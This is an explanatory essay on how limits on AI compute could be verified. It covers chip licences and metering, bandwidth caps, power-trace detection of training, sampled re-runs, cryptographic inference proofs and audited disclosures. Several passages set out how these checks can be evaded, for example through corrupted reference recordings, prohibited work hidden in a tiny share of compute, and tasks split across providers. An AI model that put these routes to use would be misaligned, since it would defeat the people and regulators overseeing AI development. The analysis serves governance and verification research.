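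A meter can also enforce a licence. The chip starts with an allowance that shrinks as it computes. To renew the allowance, a regulator sends a message signed with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature against a matching public key built into it. If the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down. In one scheme that Ansari describes, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expires.

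Keep the Future Human lists metered licences and speed limits among the controls that chips could enforce, and says the relevant chips already have the hardware needed for a first version. Ansari judges that secure metering and off-switches still need research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years for the new chips to become widespread enough. Both views may be right. Existing security features could support a first version for cooperative companies, but their makers designed them to protect cloud customers from one another, not to withstand a government that owns the chips and can take them apart.

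Even a perfect meter would count a chip's operations but not show what they were for. Suppose a government limited each task to 50 million tokens and licensed chips for that amount at a time. A business answering thousands of customers' questions would need a new licence every few hours, and so would someone running a single task that exceeded the limit. The regulator would have to know what each user was doing to decide whose licence to renew.

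### Why bandwidth limits hardly affect inference

Another way to control a cluster is to restrict the connections between its chips. In the simplest version, each chip has a list of other chips it may connect to, which limits the size of any cluster. Scher and Thiergart think it is especially promising to limit bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry each second. In their example, a group of 128 chips has fast internal connections but very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could serve a language model but would be nearly useless for a training run spread over many groups.

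Training needs much more communication because all the chips are working on the same model. In the standard method, each group processes part of a batch of text and calculates how every parameter should change. The groups then have to combine their results before the next step. For the example model, each group's results are 90 billion numbers, or 180 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Suppose eight groups of 128 H100s run at half speed and process 4 million tokens per training step. The computation for each step takes about four seconds. If each group can send only 10 megabytes per second, sending its results takes five hours, which makes training thousands of times slower.

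For inference, only text has to enter and leave. One group running the example model at half speed could process about 350,000 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, that is 1.4 megabytes per second, well within the limit.

Newer training methods weaken this approach by exchanging data less often. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Inspectors therefore can't rule out that separate groups are training a model together just because the connections between them are slow. A single group of 128 H100s could also train a model alone, and at half their peak speed the chips would reach MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP in about six months. A treaty with such a low cap would need smaller groups or additional checks.

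The two sources also disagree about how ready the technology is. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors with physical access to the site could set up bandwidth limits with minor changes to existing technology. Ansari agrees that limits on the equipment around the chips are possible in the near term, but considers limits built into the chips themselves speculative.

Bandwidth limits can help enforce a training cap without interfering with chatbots, because inference needs little bandwidth. For the same reason, they can't enforce an inference cap. A group of chips can make a million attempts at a problem, compare them internally, and send out only the best answer. This would take less bandwidth than running a busy chat service on the same chips.

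### Telling training from inference

Inspectors can also try to recognise training from how the chips behave. Training usually works in a regular cycle of calculation and communication, while chips generating text spend much of their time reading the model's parameters from memory. Programs that analyse power use, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, according to Ansari. But nobody had systematically tested them on operators trying to disguise their work.

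*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this using the electric current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip most AI runs on. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current with a sensor outside the chip while the GPU was idle, training a model or running one. A program learned the normal patterns from idle time and inference alone, then flagged anything that didn't fit, so it needed no examples of prohibited training.

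The program flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, it detected all 188 periods of training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That false alarm rate could become a problem at scale. At one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. However, the rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm, and inspectors could ignore alarms that were brief or appeared on only one chip. More fundamentally, the method depends on a trustworthy recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that if the recording is incomplete, the program raises constant false alarms, which inspectors would notice. If someone has corrupted the recording, the program can miss training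 without any sign that something is wrong.

It is also hard to tell what a model is being used for just from knowing that chips are running it. A developer who uses a finished model to generate training data is doing inference, and so is a user making a million attempts at one problem. Kimpson's program treats declared inference as permitted work, and more of it would not look unusual. Ansari adds that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they become more similar.

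### Re-running a sample

Inspectors can learn more by repeating some of the work. The operator first records each job's model, input, output and random choices in a form that would reveal any later change. The inspectors then choose some jobs at random, run them again on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results.

They also add up the time that the declared jobs should have taken. If power meters show that the chips were busy for 100,000 chip-hours and the declared jobs account for 99,000, then 1,000 are unexplained. Scher and Thiergart describe the goal as showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

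Re-running a model's calculations on a different chip can give slightly different results, because rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations, and a tiny difference can change which token the model picks. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control these differences. The trusted computers are harder to provide, since each country must believe that the other can't use them to steal models or alter results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes intercepting data as it enters and leaves the servers, then repeating and cross-checking the calculations in a secure environment. Neither side would have to trust the other's equipment, except for simple analogue parts that both can inspect.

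A random sample is good at finding common violations and poor at finding rare ones. If a share q of the jobs break the rules and inspectors check n of them, they find at least one violation with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n

Inspectors who check jobs at random need about 3/q checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false job, where q is the share of jobs that are false. That is 300 checks if 1% of jobs are false, but 300,000 if only one in 100,000 is.

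A prohibited effort on one problem could take up a far smaller share of a company's compute. Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100s at half speed, or about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP per day. Fifty million tokens from the example model would use about two millionths of a day's compute. If all jobs used equal amounts of compute, inspectors would need about 1.4 million checks to have a 95% chance of picking even one job from the effort. That job would still pass the check, because the company's record of it would be true. Repeating it wouldn't reveal its connection to thousands of other jobs, which is what would make the effort a violation.

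The overview also warns that checking only overall figures, such as a model's total training compute or the split between training and inference, is probably not enough. Checking a per-task inference limit requires even more detail.

### Cryptographic proof

Cryptography could remove the need to rerun the computation or trust anyone's computers. A company would publish a commitment to a model, a kind of fingerprint that doesn't reveal the parameters. It could then supply a mathematical proof with each answer that this model produced the answer. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the model.

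The difficulty has been the time needed to produce a proof. In 2025, Baker and colleagues cited a figure of 803 seconds for one proof, compared with an ordinary inference speed of 668 tokens per second. At that speed, the model could write about 536,000 tokens in 803 seconds, so if each proof covers one token, proving is about 500,000 times slower than ordinary inference.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. This figure and the earlier one come from different systems and may not measure quite the same thing, but overhead has probably fallen by a factor of thousands.

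With that overhead, proving every answer would still take too much compute. Instead, a company could commit to all its answers, let an auditor pick one in 1,000, and prove only those. If the picked answers were of typical length, this would add about 7% to 10% to the company's inference compute. A company that regularly substituted another model would probably be caught.

Anthropic says such proofs could help verify compliance with rules that slow AI development. They would be most useful for checking which model a company runs, such as whether a treaty permits it. They would be less useful for limiting inference, because a proof of one answer doesn't show how many other answers someone generated and threw away. To prove that a user made only 100 attempts, the company would have to account for everything else its chips did, and other companies would have to do the same.

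### How ready are the tools?

Ansari's September 2026 survey covers 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, mostly at the companies that run models for customers. For 15 of them, at least one large provider already uses the underlying technology. These include counting tokens, setting account quotas, identifying the account behind each request and suspending access. Two need further integration, and two others, including cryptographic proof, need research. Ansari rated the last, monitoring the power used by individual requests, as speculative.

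The figure of 15 shows that the technology exists, but not that it would stop someone determined to get around it. Ansari therefore also rated each method against users, model developers, people who modify models, and operators who run them, each with low, medium or high resources. The table shows the results for users and operators.

| Who is trying to avoid the rule | Methods rated adequate, out of 20 |
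|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 |
| User with a state's resources | 3 |
| State running its own AI service | 0 |

Seventeen methods were inadequate against a state that runs its own service, and three gave partial protection. Most of the methods depend on the operator to keep honest records, apply the limits and hand over the data. A government that wants to break an agreement can run models on its own chips and do none of this.

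The ratings are mainly one person's judgement. A second person rated the readiness of seven of the 20 methods, agreed on five, and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two. FlashProve appeared after the survey, and Kimpson's results make power monitoring look less speculative, at least for whole chips. But the main pattern is the same, because both methods would still need a state's cooperation or access to its machines.

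### Audited disclosures

Larsen and Dean give the most detailed plan for checking companies' own records, which they need for their proposal to limit the share of compute used for capabilities research. Each company would log every job on its chips, with the time used, the type of chip and who started it. For inference, the log would also include the model, the number of tokens, and whether the results went into training. The company would then sort the jobs into categories, using both AI and human judgement, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks.

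An outside auditor would check the figures. The published report would include unresolved discrepancies, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had not counted as capabilities research.

Lifland explains that the log has to cover all of a company's chips because the company can do prohibited work on any that are unmonitored. This applies even to rules that don't mention compute, such as a delay before staff may use a new model.

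Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method could withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat. With additional measures, they estimate that auditors could limit the error to about 6%. That figure is an early estimate rather than a test result, and they say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

An error of 6% may be acceptable if the purpose is to slow capabilities research. If it means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 15% of its compute for capabilities research could be using 21%. That would weaken the slowdown but leave most of it in place.

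For limits on smaller amounts of compute, 6% is a lot. In a company running 100,000 H100s at half speed, 6% is 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP per day. In the worst case, that would be enough for 28,000 prohibited runs a day, each of 50 million tokens, or, over about four days, a training run above MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. So an audit accurate enough to show how a company divides its compute can still miss everything that a strict inference limit would prohibit.

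### The computation behind one task

An honest company could still use the same logs to help enforce a limit on its customers, and an auditor could check each account's total. But the company would have to work out which requests belonged to the same task.

Verifying an inference limit would usually require looking at what customers wrote, which many of them don't allow. Larsen and Dean's logs leave out the text for customers whose contracts forbid keeping it. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications, and says it is unclear whether privacy laws would permit as much monitoring as enforcement needs. Inspecting a training run is less sensitive because it involves a developer's work rather than millions of people's conversations.

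Some companies are making themselves unable to read customers' requests. The customer's text stays encrypted until it reaches a protected machine, whose hardware certifies which code can read it (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). OpenAI said in November that it was testing such a system.

In principle, the certified code could also count each customer's tokens and report only the total. Regulators could then check that the counting code was running without seeing any text. This would be a good way to enforce a limit per account. A limit per task would require the code to identify which requests belonged to the same task, and customers would have to accept software that analysed their private work for a regulator.

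Users can also spread their work over several cloud providers, each of which sees only part of it. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think providers could probably detect workloads split up to avoid regulation. Repeated sampling may be harder to recognise than a divided training run, because the attempts don't need to exchange data. Providers could compare the identities of their largest customers, but Ansari notes that the providers, their data centres and the user may all be in different countries, in which case no single government could demand all the records.

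Inference also needs much less hardware than frontier training. MIRI's draft would allow up to sixteen H100s outside a monitored site. At full speed, these can process 50 million tokens with the example model in less than ten minutes. Koopmanschap and Barten left consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, though some of these can run smaller models.

Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring all of a model's inference is difficult because inspectors would have to know about every copy. They suggest using strong security to keep a model's parameters inside one data centre and monitoring that site closely. Inspectors could then at least be sure that all of the model's inference ran on machines they could see. A government could require this for new models, but the requirement would come too late for models that people have already downloaded.
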